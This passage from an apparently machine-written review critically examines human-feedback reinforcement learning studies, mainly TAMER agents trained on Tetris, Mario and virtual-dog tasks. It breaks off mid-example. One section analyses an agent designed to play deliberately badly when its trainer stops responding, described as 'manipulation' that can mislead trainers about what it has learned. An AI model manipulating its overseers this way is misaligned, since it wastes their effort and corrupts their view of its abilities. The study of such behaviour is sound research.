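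The 2013 paper concludes that the score graph led to better agents and the uncertainty graph to worse ones, "though not significant". The 2015 article reports the same p-values, but its abstract says without qualification that performance "increases only in response to the addition of performance-oriented information". That claim is too strong, because the data are compatible with either graph helping, harming or doing nothing.

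Li and colleagues also point out that the uncertainty group stayed below the others throughout training, and the score group stayed above. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because the curves follow the same 51 agents from one test to the next, so a group that happened to include a few good trainers would stay ahead. When someone stopped training, their agent's last score also carried forward into every later average.

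The same curves show that the agents made all their progress in roughly the first 600 pieces. Most of the extra training came after that, when there was little left to gain, at least with this algorithm. So even if the score graph did produce better agents, longer training is unlikely to be the reason.

### Where the feedback fell

Li and colleagues suspected that people who saw the uncertainty graph were pressing keys to bring the bar down, so they compared the boards on which each group gave feedback. They used principal component analysis, which replaces many related measurements with a few combined ones, to reduce each board to two numbers. The first mostly reflected the height of the stack and the number of holes, and accounted for 45% of the variation between boards. The second reflected the shape of the stack, from piled up in the middle to piled up at the sides, and accounted for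 9%.

For the first 300 pieces, the three groups gave feedback on similar boards. After that, people with the score graph mostly gave feedback on fairly level boards, while people with the uncertainty graph gave it on a much wider range, including many boards piled up in the middle. The 2013 paper says that feedback on such boards would intuitively do little good. Some people in the uncertainty group didn't spread their feedback this way, and they had better agents.

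This fits the suspicion, but the cause could also run the other way. An agent that plays badly builds odd-looking stacks, and a conscientious trainer will respond to them. Li and colleagues reply that the groups diverged early, when the agents should still have been playing alike. But TAMER learns quickly, and by piece 300 each agent had learned from a different person's feedback, so the agents may already have been playing differently. The uncertainty group also pressed more often, and more presses will cover more kinds of board. Li and colleagues judged the spread by eye from scatter plots, without a test that accounted for the number of presses.

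The uncertainty graph was meant to get trainers to give feedback on a wide range of boards, so the important question is whether their presses on those boards reflected real opinions, which the plots can't show.

### A simulation of random presses

The 2015 article studies this question with a simulated trainer. When the trainer rates a placement as good or bad, it gives the matching feedback. When it has no rating for a placement, it presses a random key with probability ε and otherwise does nothing.

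Li and colleagues built these trainers from the control group's records. They assumed that the trainer had no opinion on any piece that got no feedback, and added a random reward or punishment to a share ε of those pieces. They did this ten times for each trainer, trained new TAMER agents on the altered records, and measured the agents' uncertainty and final scores. They tried six values of ε between 0.1 and 0.5.

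Random presses do harm because TAMER learns nothing from silence but always learns from a press. Suppose the agent correctly expects feedback of +0.5 for a certain placement. A random reward of +1 gives an error of +0.5, and a random punishment of −1 gives an error of −1.5. The average error is −0.5, so random presses gradually pull the prediction back to zero and add noise, while the bar on the uncertainty graph still falls.

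As ε rose, both the uncertainty and the scores fell. At ε = 0.25, where random presses replace a quarter of the neutral judgements, both were close to the real uncertainty group's overall averages. This value also matched the group's uncertainty over the first 400 pieces, but 0.5 matched better after that. Li and colleagues suggest that people became more distracted once the agent had stopped improving. Distraction at that stage hardly affected the final score, which would explain why 0.25 predicts the score well but doesn't fit the later uncertainty.

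The simulation shows that a moderate amount of careless pressing would be enough to cause a drop of this size, but not that anyone pressed carelessly. Li and colleagues compared several values of ε but no other kind of trainer, such as one who judges every piece honestly but is often wrong about close calls. A silent trainer in the control group may have been satisfied or out of the room rather than neutral. The drop itself, from 926.5 rows to 645.1, may be due to chance.

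### "You get what you measure"

Li and colleagues connect their results to a saying from research on organisations: "you get what you measure". If a company counts the lines of code that its programmers write, it will get more lines of code. Applied to trainers, the argument goes like this:

1. People who can see a number try to improve it.
2. A trainer can improve the uncertainty number with any press, but can improve the score only by making the agent play better.
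3. Effort that goes into the number comes at the expense of other aims, including careful judgement.
4. So the uncertainty graph produces lower uncertainty and worse agents, and the score graph produces better agents.

The second premise follows from the formula and the rules of Tetris. The evidence for the first is that the agent's uncertainty fell in the group that saw it. But uncertainty falls whenever people give more feedback, so it would also have fallen if they gave more because the moving bars made the game livelier.

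The experiment doesn't measure the third premise directly. Li and colleagues could have asked a strong Tetris player to judge a sample of the placements, then checked how often each group's feedback agreed with those judgments. The closest evidence comes from a personality questionnaire that 38 people filled in. In the uncertainty group, people who described themselves as more empathetic trained worse agents (r = −0.73, p = .004). Perhaps they felt sorry for the agent, as one of Simon's teachers did, and gave feedback to relieve its apparent confusion. But the table reports 24 correlations, and this one misses the threshold of about .002 that a cautious correction for so many tests would set. Competitiveness, which should have mattered to people watching a score, didn't correlate with anything.

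This conclusion has the weakest support, since neither difference in scores was significant. Even if the differences are real, they could have other causes. The uncertainty graph changed with every piece, so it may have drawn trainers' attention away from the board more than the score graph, which changed slowly. Trainers may instead have taken the explanation in the instructions as a request to keep the bar low and tried to comply. Testing a graph of random bars that moved as often as the uncertainty graph would help to separate these possibilities, as would testing the uncertainty graph without the explanation.

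I find the argument plausible as a warning about the second premise, because the uncertainty graph rewarded people simply for pressing, and those who saw it pressed much more.

### Ranking trainers against each other

Li and colleagues next tried making the score more motivating. In *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents* (2014), 85 people trained Tetris agents through a Facebook app. One group saw no extra information, and another saw the score graph. A third also saw a leaderboard that ranked their agent against their friends' agents and those of all other users. The fourth had the leaderboard and received Facebook notifications about their rank while away from the app.

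Both groups with a leaderboard trained for longer, gave feedback on more pieces and had better agents. The notifications raised the average training time further but did not improve the agents. The median training time fell, so a few enthusiasts probably account for the increase in the average.

Li and colleagues estimated how much attention people paid to the leaderboard by counting how often the mouse pointer passed over its tabs. More than half of the people moved the pointer over a tab at least once, and those who did so more often tended to have better agents (r = 0.72 without notifications and 0.67 with them). This doesn't mean looking at the leaderboard made them better trainers, because people have more chances to look if they train for longer and more reason to look if their agents are doing well.

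A fuller paper on the 85 trainers, *Learning from Human Reward Benefits from Socio-competitive Feedback* (2014), suggests that the notifications didn't help because some people may have been teaching more complex behaviour that suits a different way of scoring. In many versions of Tetris, for example, clearing four rows at once earns more than clearing them one by one, and an agent trained to wait for such chances could do worse on a plain count of rows. *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2017) then reported that the notifications did improve learning, and that agents from both leaderboard groups did better under a scoring rule closer to what trainers may have wanted. Because the findings on the notifications conflict, it is hard to rely much on either.

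The group's largest experiment took place in a science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario for up to 15 minutes. Family members and friends trained side by side, each with their own agent. Everyone saw the score graph, and some also saw a leaderboard with the names and latest scores of the others in the room, so the experiment tests what a ranking adds to a score. Li and colleagues also told some people that their facial expressions would help to train the agent, although only key presses counted. They analysed data from 498 trainers.

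Three reports on this experiment give different impressions of the result:

- Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015), in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, compared the groups in pairs. Among people who used only keys, those with the leaderboard gave slightly more feedback (p = .05, r = 0.10). Among those who also used their faces, the difference was smaller (p = .15). The agents' final scores did not differ significantly in either comparison (p = .30 and .21).
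- Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, used an analysis of variance, which tests several factors together, and found that competition improved learning (p = .035) and helped the best trainers most (p = .01).
- Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, again report better learning, but describe the increase in feedback as not significant.

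The 2020 article also reports an analysis that sorted agents by the highest level of the game they usually reached. Finishing a level earns 100 points and a coin earns one, so the level is nearly equivalent to the score. Sorting by level makes small differences easier to detect, but the groups compared within a level were not formed by random assignment. The pairwise tests are more reliable, and they suggest that ranking people who can already see a score has at most a small effect.

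The museum trainers are also evidence against the saying about measurement. Their agents improved quickly while the agents were learning to run to the right, which finishes the level. Then the scores fell, because people began to teach things like picking up mushrooms, which earns no points and made Mario stop or turn back. The trainers could see the score the whole time, so displaying a score doesn't always outweigh what trainers already want the agent to do.

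### What a display should measure

More feedback helps only if it is good enough. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) used artificial trainers to vary the frequency and consistency of advice independently. Consistency greatly affected how much reward the learners collected, while frequency had little effect. When the advice was inconsistent, giving more of it slightly lowered the reward. A display that only prompts trainers to give more feedback will therefore just add to a careless trainer's errors.

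Some incentives to do more can still help. *Measuring the Effect of “Bottom-Up” Gamification* cites a study by Feyisetan and colleagues in which points, badges and leaderboards made image labelling cheaper and more accurate. Displaying coverage can help too. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021), novices who taught a motorised pendulum by demonstration gave better demonstrations and trained better learners when they had guidance based on a mathematical measure of how useful their examples were as a set. Unlike a random key press, which contains no judgement, even a clumsy demonstration contains a movement to learn from.

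Researchers can miss the problem if they evaluate a display by how much the number it shows improves. *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (2022) describes inflatable bags around a robot's arm that swell when the robot is unsure, so that a person guiding the arm can feel it. One measure of success was how much the person's demonstration reduced the robot's uncertainty. The uncertainty graph in Tetris also did very well by that measure.

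The score graph avoids this problem because careless presses don't clear rows. But it needs a task with a score, and if a program can compute the score, an agent can usually learn from it directly. Interactive shaping is most useful for tasks where nobody has written down a score. The same difficulty arises in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), where people compare two stretches of an agent's behaviour. In one experiment, the researchers tried to steer people's choices towards a chosen model of preference by showing them how much reward each stretch had earned, or how far it fell short of the best possible behaviour. Calculating either number requires the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal, so the experiment can show how far people follow a number, but this method can't replace their judgement on a new task.

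For tasks without a score, the interface could show how accurately the agent predicts the trainer's next signal. A TAMER agent already makes this prediction, and random presses would keep its accuracy near 50%. But a trainer who praised everything would bring it to 100%, so this measure can't be used alone. A better test would show the trainer two unlabelled clips, from before and after the latest round of feedback, and plot how often they prefer the newer one. This would take some of the trainer's time, but feedback would raise the line only if the trainer judged that the agent's behaviour had improved.

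## Behaving worse when the trainer stops responding

The Tetris graphs changed only what appeared beside the agent's play, but an agent can also change how it plays to get more feedback. Knox and colleagues tried this in *How humans teach agents*. When a trainer gave less feedback, the agent started choosing placements that it predicted the trainer would dislike. The researchers expected the trainer to respond to the bad play with more feedback, which would give the agent more examples to learn from and eventually improve its play.

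The paper describes two experiments in which undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. The keys worked as in the graph experiment, with signal strength limited to 4 in either direction. The tests were also similar. The researchers saved a copy of each agent every 80 pieces and later ran it without a trainer. In these test games the agent always took the greedy action, so bad behaviour during training could affect the scores only through what the agent learned.

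### Teaching or critiquing

The first experiment varied what people believed about their role. Twenty-seven people knew that the agent was learning from them. The researchers told another 30 that they were critiquing a recording of an agent learning, although the agent was learning from their feedback too. Knox and colleagues disagreed about what would happen. Their main guess was that people who knew they were teaching would give much less feedback once the agent did reasonably well, which might produce worse agents. The other guess was that these people would pay more attention and train better agents.

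Neither guess was right. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they gave feedback (p > .60) or in how well their agents played (p > .33). An experiment with too few people can also produce a result like this, so Knox and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data on feedback were 4.67 times as probable if the role made no difference as if it made some difference. The factor for the agents' play was 4.28. Someone who started with even odds should end up a little over 80% confident, for each measure, that the role made no difference.

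The alternative hypothesis in this calculation assigns half its probability to differences larger than one standard deviation, so the result is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. Some people in the critiquing group may also have noticed that the supposed recording responded to their key presses.

Knox and colleagues conclude that researchers don't need to deceive trainers about their role to get good training from them. Since beliefs about the role had made so little difference, they turned to the agent's behaviour. They also reworded the instructions, telling trainers to press a key if they felt it was necessary to reward or punish the agent, rather than if it had made a good or bad move. This lowered the usual rate of feedback, as intended, which left more room for the agent's behaviour to raise it.

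### How the agent reacted to silence

In the second experiment, the feedback-frequency experiment, the program kept a running measure of how often the trainer had responded lately. It updated two numbers after each piece, both starting at zero:

a ← 0.2a + 1 if the trainer gave feedback, or 0.2a if not

b ← 0.2b + 1

rate = a / b

The 0.2 is a decay factor, which makes older pieces count for less. Suppose the trainer responds to two pieces and then ignores two:

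| Piece | Feedback | a | b | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 3 | No | 0.24 | 1.24 | 0.19 |
| 4 | No | 0.048 | 1.248 | 0.04 |

If the trainer responds to the fifth piece, the rate jumps back to 0.81. In the long run the latest piece carries 80% of the weight and the one before it 16%, so the rate is high after a response and low after a skip. In an example that Knox and colleagues plot, the rate swings sharply although the trainer skipped only six of the first 40 pieces.

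The agent then ranked all the possible placements of the next piece by the feedback it predicted. It chose at random from five of them: the best, the second-best, the one a quarter of the way down, the one in the middle and the worst. The lower the rate, the more likely it was to choose one near the bottom. Knox and colleagues call any choice other than the top-ranked one "misbehavior", but note that a placement the agent ranks low may be good.

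The program counted any key the trainer pressed as a response. As with the uncertainty graph, a careless press worked as well as a considered one, and here the agent's next placement was likely to be better. The program also treated a trainer who had wandered off the same as one who had stopped responding because the agent was playing well.

### The yoked group

If this reactive agent got more feedback than an ordinary greedy one, people might simply respond more to any agent that makes bad moves, because there is more to criticize. Or they might respond more because the bad moves follow their silences and stop when they press a key. The agent's reaction to its own trainer would matter only in the second case.

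To separate these, Knox and colleagues added a group of yoked agents. They matched each trainer in this group with a trainer in the reactive group, and the yoked agent misbehaved according to the matched trainer's rate instead of its own trainer's. Say that Ann trains a reactive agent and Ben trains the agent yoked to hers. If Ann ignores pieces 40 and 41, both agents become likely to play piece 42 badly, even if Ben has commented on every piece so far. Ann can stop this by pressing a key, but Ben can't. A difference between yoked and greedy agents would show the effect of misbehaviour itself, and a difference between reactive and yoked agents would show the effect of tying it to the agent's own trainer.

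The match is only approximate. It makes the agents likely to choose placements equally far down their own rankings, but a low-ranked placement looks much worse when the agent has learned to rank placements well. If Ben's agent has learned less than Ann's, its misbehaviour will stand out less from its ordinary play.

### More misbehaviour and worse learning

Across all 79 people in the analysis, the feedback rate did not differ significantly between the groups. Contrary to the prediction, the always-greedy agents learned better than the reactive ones (p = .015) and the yoked ones (p = .024). Both differences remain narrowly significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. The reactive and yoked agents did not differ significantly from each other, which suggests that the bad placements themselves caused the harm, rather than their timing.

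Most agents either learned the game or cleared almost no rows. In the ninth of the ten tests, 23 of the 79 agents cleared at most one row per game and 47 cleared more than 100, while only two cleared between 5 and 20. A group's average therefore depends heavily on how many of its agents learned to play at all.

Knox and colleagues had also removed nine people for giving too little feedback: one from the greedy group, three from the reactive group and five from the yoked group. Because the amount of feedback was one of the outcomes, they were excluding people based on something they wanted to measure. They removed six more for stopping before 800 pieces, four of them from the yoked group. Whenever they dropped a reactive or yoked trainer, they also dropped the matched trainer.

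### The successful trainers

The evidence that misbehaviour increased feedback comes from a second analysis. Knox and colleagues point out that if an agent has never learned to play, its greedy placements are bad too, so its misbehaviour won't look any different. They therefore kept only people whose agents consistently cleared more than ten rows per game, and ignored the first 160 pieces, when many of these agents were still playing badly. Again they dropped both members of a matched pair if either failed to meet the ten-row requirement.

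| Group | How the agent chose placements | People in the full analysis | Successful trainers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Always the highest predicted feedback | 19 | 16 |
| Reactive | Worse when its own trainer went quiet | 30 | 10 |
| Yoked | Worse when another trainer went quiet | 30 | 10 |

Among these 36 people, the reactive group gave feedback most often, followed by the yoked group and then the greedy group, as Knox and colleagues had predicted. The difference between the reactive and greedy groups was marginal (p < .1). Another analysis came close to significance, with an upper confidence bound of 0.83 for the greedy group's rate and a lower bound of 0.82 for the reactive group's. They report no significance test between the reactive and yoked groups, the comparison the yoked design was meant for.

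They expected the difference to become significant soon with more participants. It might if misbehaviour caused the difference, but the cause may be how they selected the trainers. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but keeping only the successes undoes this when the treatment affects who succeeds, as it apparently did here. The table exaggerates how often the misbehaving agents failed, because the researchers dropped people in pairs. But between 47 and 56 of the 79 agents cleared more than ten rows in the ninth test. If these include the 16 successful greedy agents, only about half to two thirds of the misbehaving agents played at that level, compared with 84% of the greedy ones.

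This could create a difference between groups even if the agent's behaviour had no effect on feedback. Suppose half of the trainers in every group are diligent and respond to 90% of pieces, and the other half are casual and respond to 70%, whatever the agent does. Greedy agents succeed with both kinds of trainer, so the successful trainers in that group average 80%. Misbehaving agents succeed only with diligent trainers, so the successful trainers in that group average 90%. Misbehaviour would then appear to raise feedback by ten percentage points.

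The published results fit this explanation, but a real effect on good trainers would produce the same pattern. After the selection, the rate of feedback went up in every group, most of all in the two with misbehaving agents. Knox and colleagues say that selecting on performance biases the comparison of performance, and they rightly base their conclusions about learning on the full set of people. They treat the selection as justified for studying the rate of feedback, but if trainers who respond more also tend to succeed, it biases the rate too.

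This problem affects the comparison between the reactive and yoked groups less, because the two kinds of agent learned about equally well and the pairing filtered both groups in the same way. It is also the smallest comparison, with ten people in each group.

Research in schools had found that children who often misbehave get more attention from teachers, but researchers can't reasonably assign children at random to misbehave. Knox and colleagues write that with agents they could establish "the first causal connection between misbehavior and teacher attention". However, the randomised comparison of all 79 people found no significant effect on attention, as measured by feedback. The subset result suggests that an effect may exist among people with competent agents. That possibility is worth testing, but the result doesn't establish the connection.

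The same recordings may allow a better test. The misbehaving agents chose at random among five placements, so at any given rate chance decided whether the trainer saw the best or the worst. Comparing how often trainers responded after each placement would preserve the benefit of randomisation without excluding the unsuccessful trainers. It would show whether trainers respond immediately to a bad placement, but not whether they learn to prevent bad placements by responding more. A new experiment could also have every agent play greedily at first, select trainers by their results in that period, and then assign some of the agents to misbehave.

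### Why the misbehaving agents learned less

Knox and colleagues offer two explanations for the poorer learning.

One explanation is that the agents collected feedback on the wrong placements. To play well, an agent has to tell the best placement from the next few, and feedback on terrible placements mostly helps it tell bad from worse. Such feedback can also make the agent play worse, because TAMER's prediction is a weighted sum and can't fit every placement equally well. In an invented example, a trainer gives +2 to a placement that leaves no holes, −2 to one that leaves one hole, and −4, the lowest possible signal, to one that leaves six. A straight line through the first two points drops by 4 per hole, but the best-fitting line through all three drops by only about 0.8. An agent that learns from all three will badly underestimate how much the trainer minds the first hole, and may accept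 one to keep the stack a row lower.

Misbehaviour also leaves a worse board for later pieces. An agent that drops a piece in the worst possible place has to continue from there, so more of its training happens on boards that a good player would rarely see.

The other explanation is that the feedback got worse because the misbehaviour frustrated people or affected them in some other way. A small decline could matter a lot. In the simulations in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, learners whose artificial trainers were right 95% of the time did about as well as learners with perfect advice, but at 80% they did little better than learners with no advice. Those trainers recommended actions instead of judging them, so the figures may not apply to TAMER.

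Trainers may also find an erratic agent hard to read. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes an algorithm, Deep COACH, that always takes its most probable action in front of the trainer, although the underlying theory calls for choosing actions at random according to their probabilities. The paper argues that people can't give accurate feedback on a spurious mixture of actions, and that trainers become frustrated if they can't see their feedback change the agent's behaviour. It offers this as a reason for the design and not as a measurement of how trainers react. In the Tetris experiment, a trainer could punish a placement, watch the agent learn from the punishment, and then see a similar placement a moment later because the feedback rate had dropped. The trainer might naturally conclude that the feedback wasn't working.

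Knox and colleagues suggest a further analysis to decide between their explanations, but don't report having done it. It would train new agents on the placements that each original agent saw, with feedback from one fixed function instead of the trainers. If the greedy group's placements still produced better agents, the choice of placements would explain the difference between the groups, whereas if the difference disappeared, the quality of the feedback would explain it.

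### Exploration, exploitation or neither

Researchers usually sort a learning agent's actions into exploitation, which means taking the action that currently looks best, and exploration, which means trying something else to find out whether it is better. Knox and colleagues argue that the reactive agent's misbehaviour is neither of these:

1. An action is exploitation only if it is the greedy action.
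2. When the reactive agent misbehaves, it takes an action that it predicts will earn less. So this is not exploitation.
3. An action is exploration only if the point of taking it is to learn more about actions that greedy behaviour would rarely try.
4. The point of the reactive agent's misbehaviour is to get the trainer to give more feedback. The agent may learn something about the bad placements too, but only as a side effect.
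5. So calling this behaviour exploration leaves out its purpose, and the usual two categories don't cover everything an agent might do in front of a human trainer.

Many researchers use "exploration" for every non-greedy action, and would reject the third premise. Their definition makes the two categories cover every action, but calling an action exploration then doesn't explain why the agent took it. Knox and colleagues are right that this hides a useful distinction, because a designer who wants an agent to try unfamiliar placements would write a different rule from a designer who wants it to get the trainer to respond again.

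The fourth premise is harder to accept as it stands. The reactive agent follows a fixed formula, with no goal concerning the trainer and no prediction of how the trainer will respond, so the purpose behind its misbehaviour is its designers'. Knox and colleagues partly allow for this by discussing an agent that predicts the effects of its actions and acts on goals. In support of the premise, they write that the reactive group's feedback was "sometimes significantly" more frequent than that of other groups, but they report nothing stronger than p < .1 in their results section. The argument doesn't depend on the misbehaviour having worked, though, since an action can be an attempt to get attention even if it fails.

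A more basic objection is that the puzzle disappears if the agent's state includes the trainer. So far, s has meant the board and the falling piece. Let the state instead be the pair (s, z), where z is the trainer state, and let the agent value actions by their long-run results. Suppose that feedback on the next few pieces would be worth five extra rows later. A good placement has a 20% chance of getting a distracted trainer to give that feedback, and a bad one has a 60% chance but loses one row. The good placement is then worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 row and the bad one 0.6 × 5 − 1 = 2 rows. The bad placement is therefore the greedy action, and choosing it is exploitation. If the agent doesn't yet know those percentages and misbehaves to estimate them, it is exploring.

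This objection seems right, and Knox and colleagues allow for it. They limit their claim to agents that learn the values of actions for the task and can't represent the trainer as part of what they value. Every TAMER agent, including theirs, is of this kind. For such agents, acting to affect the trainer does fall outside the two categories, because nothing in the agent's estimates can favour it. The argument therefore shows a gap in how these agents represent their situation, more than a third kind of action that every learning agent must have.

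### Asking for help by failing

A robot can also prompt a person to help by visibly failing. In *Learning and interacting in human-robot domains*, Nicolescu and Mataric (2001) built a mobile robot that learned tasks from its experience with a person and could get that person's help during a task without explicitly asking. If an action failed, for example because a gate was blocked or an object was out of reach, the robot kept repeating it, so a person watching could see what it was trying to do and what was in the way. Nicolescu and Mataric call this "communication by acting".

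Knox and colleagues distinguish this robot from their own Tetris agent, which was supposed to use the extra feedback to improve. The robot gets help after it has learned the task, so the help gets it through the present difficulty but doesn't make it better at working alone.

The two also differ in what a person can correctly infer from the behaviour. The robot's failure is real, and repeating the action shows where the problem lies. The Tetris agent makes a bad placement when it has a better one available, because the trainer stopped responding. A trainer who takes the placement as a sign of what the agent has learned will be wrong, and may spend time correcting a mistake that the agent already predicts they will dislike. Simon's gestures misled people because they were hard to interpret, whereas the Tetris agent's misbehaviour could mislead people even when they interpret it in the most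 natural way.

Knox and colleagues say the least speculative description of the behaviour is "manipulation", whether or not that word fits an agent with no model of its trainer. They also suggest that bad play may serve as a punishment for inattention, especially for trainers who care how the agent does. The experiment can't distinguish these interpretations because it recorded key presses, not what people thought was happening.

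They also warn that an agent able to draw a trainer back in shouldn't always do so, because training takes human effort. As one alternative, they suggest an agent that measures its confidence and calls on the trainer only when it is unsure. This would avoid a problem with the reactive rule, which makes the agent play worst when a satisfied trainer stops giving feedback.

### Later tests

Knox and colleagues called for both experiments to be repeated with robots, other tasks and other ways of teaching. There appears to be no direct replication of the feedback-frequency experiment, and no later study in which an agent deliberately misbehaves when its own trainer stops responding.

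The closest later test used speed. Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, had people reward and punish a virtual dog as it tried to carry out commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". The dog always did what was best for the task it thought most likely, but it slowed down when it was unsure which action was right. The program measured this uncertainty as the entropy of its beliefs about the best action:

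H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability that a given action is the best one, and the sum runs over all the actions. When the dog is certain which action is best, H is 0 and each step takes about 0.5 seconds. When two actions are equally likely to be best, H is about 0.69 and each step takes about 1.8 seconds. A step never takes longer than 2 seconds.

Sixty people recruited online each trained two dogs with different speed settings. They gave a variable-speed dog feedback more often when it moved slowly than when it moved fast. The variable-speed dog needed significantly fewer steps than a dog that always moved fast, and significantly less time than one that always moved slowly, with no significant loss of accuracy. It also got about as much total feedback as the fast dog, despite taking fewer steps.

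This is better evidence that an agent can shift feedback towards moments when it needs it, but we can't learn much from it about misbehaviour. As with Sophie's glances, the extra time alone could explain the extra feedback, since a slow dog gives people up to four times as long to respond to each step. Peng and colleagues say they have no evidence on whether people read the dog's speed as a sign of confidence. They also cite Knox and colleagues' finding that deliberately bad actions can encourage more feedback, but don't mention that it came only from the successful trainers and was marginal even among them.

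In another condition, the instructions explained that the dog's behaviour would depend on its confidence. People who read this gave significantly more feedback than people who trained the same kind of dog without the explanation. Accuracy, training time and the number of steps were about the same in both groups, so the extra feedback again did not clearly improve learning.

Of the people who expressed a preference, 73% chose the dog that moved at a constant speed over the one whose speed varied, because they found the constant-speed dog easier to predict or control.

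## Trainers who raise their standards as the agent improves

Knox and colleagues hoped that bad behaviour would bring more feedback, but good behaviour affects feedback too. Suppose an owner gives a dog a treat for walking to the gate on Monday, and by Friday the dog does it every time. The owner might then give a treat on only one walk in three, give a pat instead, or scold the dog for stopping at the gate rather than going through.

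A dog owner who starts giving fewer or smaller treats may have raised their standards. But a bored or tired owner would also give fewer treats, and perhaps smaller ones, whatever the dog did. Fatigue is a much poorer explanation when the owner scolds the dog on Friday for behavior that earned it a treat on Monday. A switch from reward to punishment for the same behavior is therefore better evidence of a rising standard than a drop in the number or size of feedback signals.

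### Fewer signals

Researchers call a decline in the number of feedback signals tapering. The Tetris trainers tapered sharply after their third game, but Sophie's trainers gave more feedback as she improved. In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues looked for tapering in 30 people who taught a virtual dog to follow commands such as "move to the yellow room". They chose to repeat the training for a command in 54 of 180 tasks, and the number of signals fell over time in 38 of those 54 (70.4%).

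Peng and colleagues expected people to stop giving feedback once they thought the dog had learned the command, and then only watch to check. In 84% of the cases where feedback fell, the dog had reached its goal in the session before. That figure alone doesn't support their expectation, because people trained the dog successfully in 90% of all tasks, so most declines would follow a success even if the two were unrelated. To test it, we would also need to know how often feedback fell after a failure, which the paper doesn't report.

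Fatigue could also explain the decline. Peng and colleagues suggest it as a reason people ran 37% fewer training sessions with dogs that moved slowly.

The number of signals can even fall without any change in the trainer. Someone who consistently punishes every wrong turn and ignores every right one will go from five signals to none as the dog goes from five mistakes to none, even though their standard stays the same. Many people in this study did respond mainly to mistakes. A dog that knows the way also takes fewer steps, which leaves less to comment on.

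### Smaller signals

An experimenter can separate the size of signals from their number by asking the trainer to respond to every step. Ho, Cushman and colleagues did this in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, using a virtual dog on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog started at the bottom left and had to walk up two tiles and then right two tiles to a house at the top right, staying out of a garden that covered the four tiles at the bottom right. After each step, the trainer set a slider between −1 (a mild electric shock) and 1 (treats), with scolding at −0.5, doing nothing at 0 and praise at 0.5.

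In one experiment, 37 people trained a dog for eight "game days". They believed it was learning from them, but it followed a script in which it wandered at random for two days, improved, and made no mistakes on days six and seven. The reward they gave for a correct step along the path fell by about 0.034 per day but was still about 0.65 on the last day. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog behaved perfectly for seven consecutive days. The reward fell by about 0.047 per day and ended at about 0.43, a little less than the value of verbal praise.

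The signals got smaller, but everyone saw the dog improve on the same schedule, so the experiments can't separate the effect of improvement from the effect of time. The lower final reward in the longer version suggests that rewards kept shrinking while the dog's behaviour stayed the same. Trainers may have become more confident that the dog had learned, or become bored.

### The same step after bad, mediocre and good behaviour

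*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) examined whether trainers' feedback changed sign. People recruited online trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green tiles. After each step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels for punishments (scolding and a mild electric shock) and rewards (praise and treats). The slider always started in the middle, at "Do Nothing".

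The dog followed a script, so feedback had no effect on it. It made three runs from the same tile. On the first two, depending on the group, it walked straight through the green tiles, took a mediocre route that avoided them but was longer than necessary, or took the shortest permitted route. On the last run, it always took the mediocre route, which started with a step to the left. MacGlashan and colleagues compared responses to that step across groups.

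| Behaviour in the first two runs | Median feedback on the step | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (through the green tiles) | +24 | +9.8 | 22.2 |
| Mediocre (the long way round) | −23.5 | −18.3 | 24.6 |
| Good (the shortest permitted route) | −18 | −10.8 | 20.7 |

If the labels were evenly spaced, as on Ho and colleagues' slider, a typical trainer praised the dog for a step after bad behaviour but scolded it for the same step after mediocre behaviour.

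Feedback given after bad behaviour differed significantly from feedback given after mediocre or good behaviour (p < .01 for both, corrected for multiple comparisons). The mediocre and good groups did not differ significantly from each other.

It is less certain that trainers of a bad dog generally approved of the step. The test for positive feedback was one-tailed (Z = 1.71, p < .05), and a two-tailed test would give p of about .09. Trainers also evidently disagreed about whether a detour by a previously bad dog deserved praise. The median feedback was +24 but the mean was only 9.8, so the lower half of the group must have averaged below zero.

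Unlike the first study of Sophie, this experiment varies the agent's earlier behaviour while keeping the judged action the same. But the groups also differed in what they were told before training. MacGlashan and colleagues told people that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of each behaviour. Someone told that a dog is bad might welcome any step away from the green tiles, even without having watched the dog's first two runs.

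The labels don't weaken a test of whether a trainer's beliefs about a learner affect feedback, since a label and a demonstration both work by changing those beliefs. They matter more in a study of co-adaptation, where the agent's own behaviour has to change the beliefs. Repeating the three runs without labels would show how much the agent's behaviour alone affects feedback.

The script also makes the dog seem more responsive to feedback in one group than in the other. People who scolded the bad dog for crossing green tiles then saw it stop, while people who scolded the mediocre dog for its detour saw it take the same detour again. Some of the praise and punishment may therefore have been for whether the dog listened. Letting people watch the first two runs without giving feedback would remove this difference.

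### The advantage function

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage function:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Q(s,a) is the total future reward expected if the agent takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total expected if the agent behaves as usual from the start, so it is the average of the Q values in that state, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. "Reward" here means success at the task as the trainer sees it, not the trainer's feedback. The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. If trainers base their feedback on the advantage, V(s) is their standard, and it rises as the agent improves.

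In a preprint of the paper, MacGlashan and colleagues show how the sign can change, using a state with three possible actions. They assume that the agent already behaves perfectly everywhere else, so the Q values stay fixed while its behaviour in this state changes. Suppose the actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The feedback is then:

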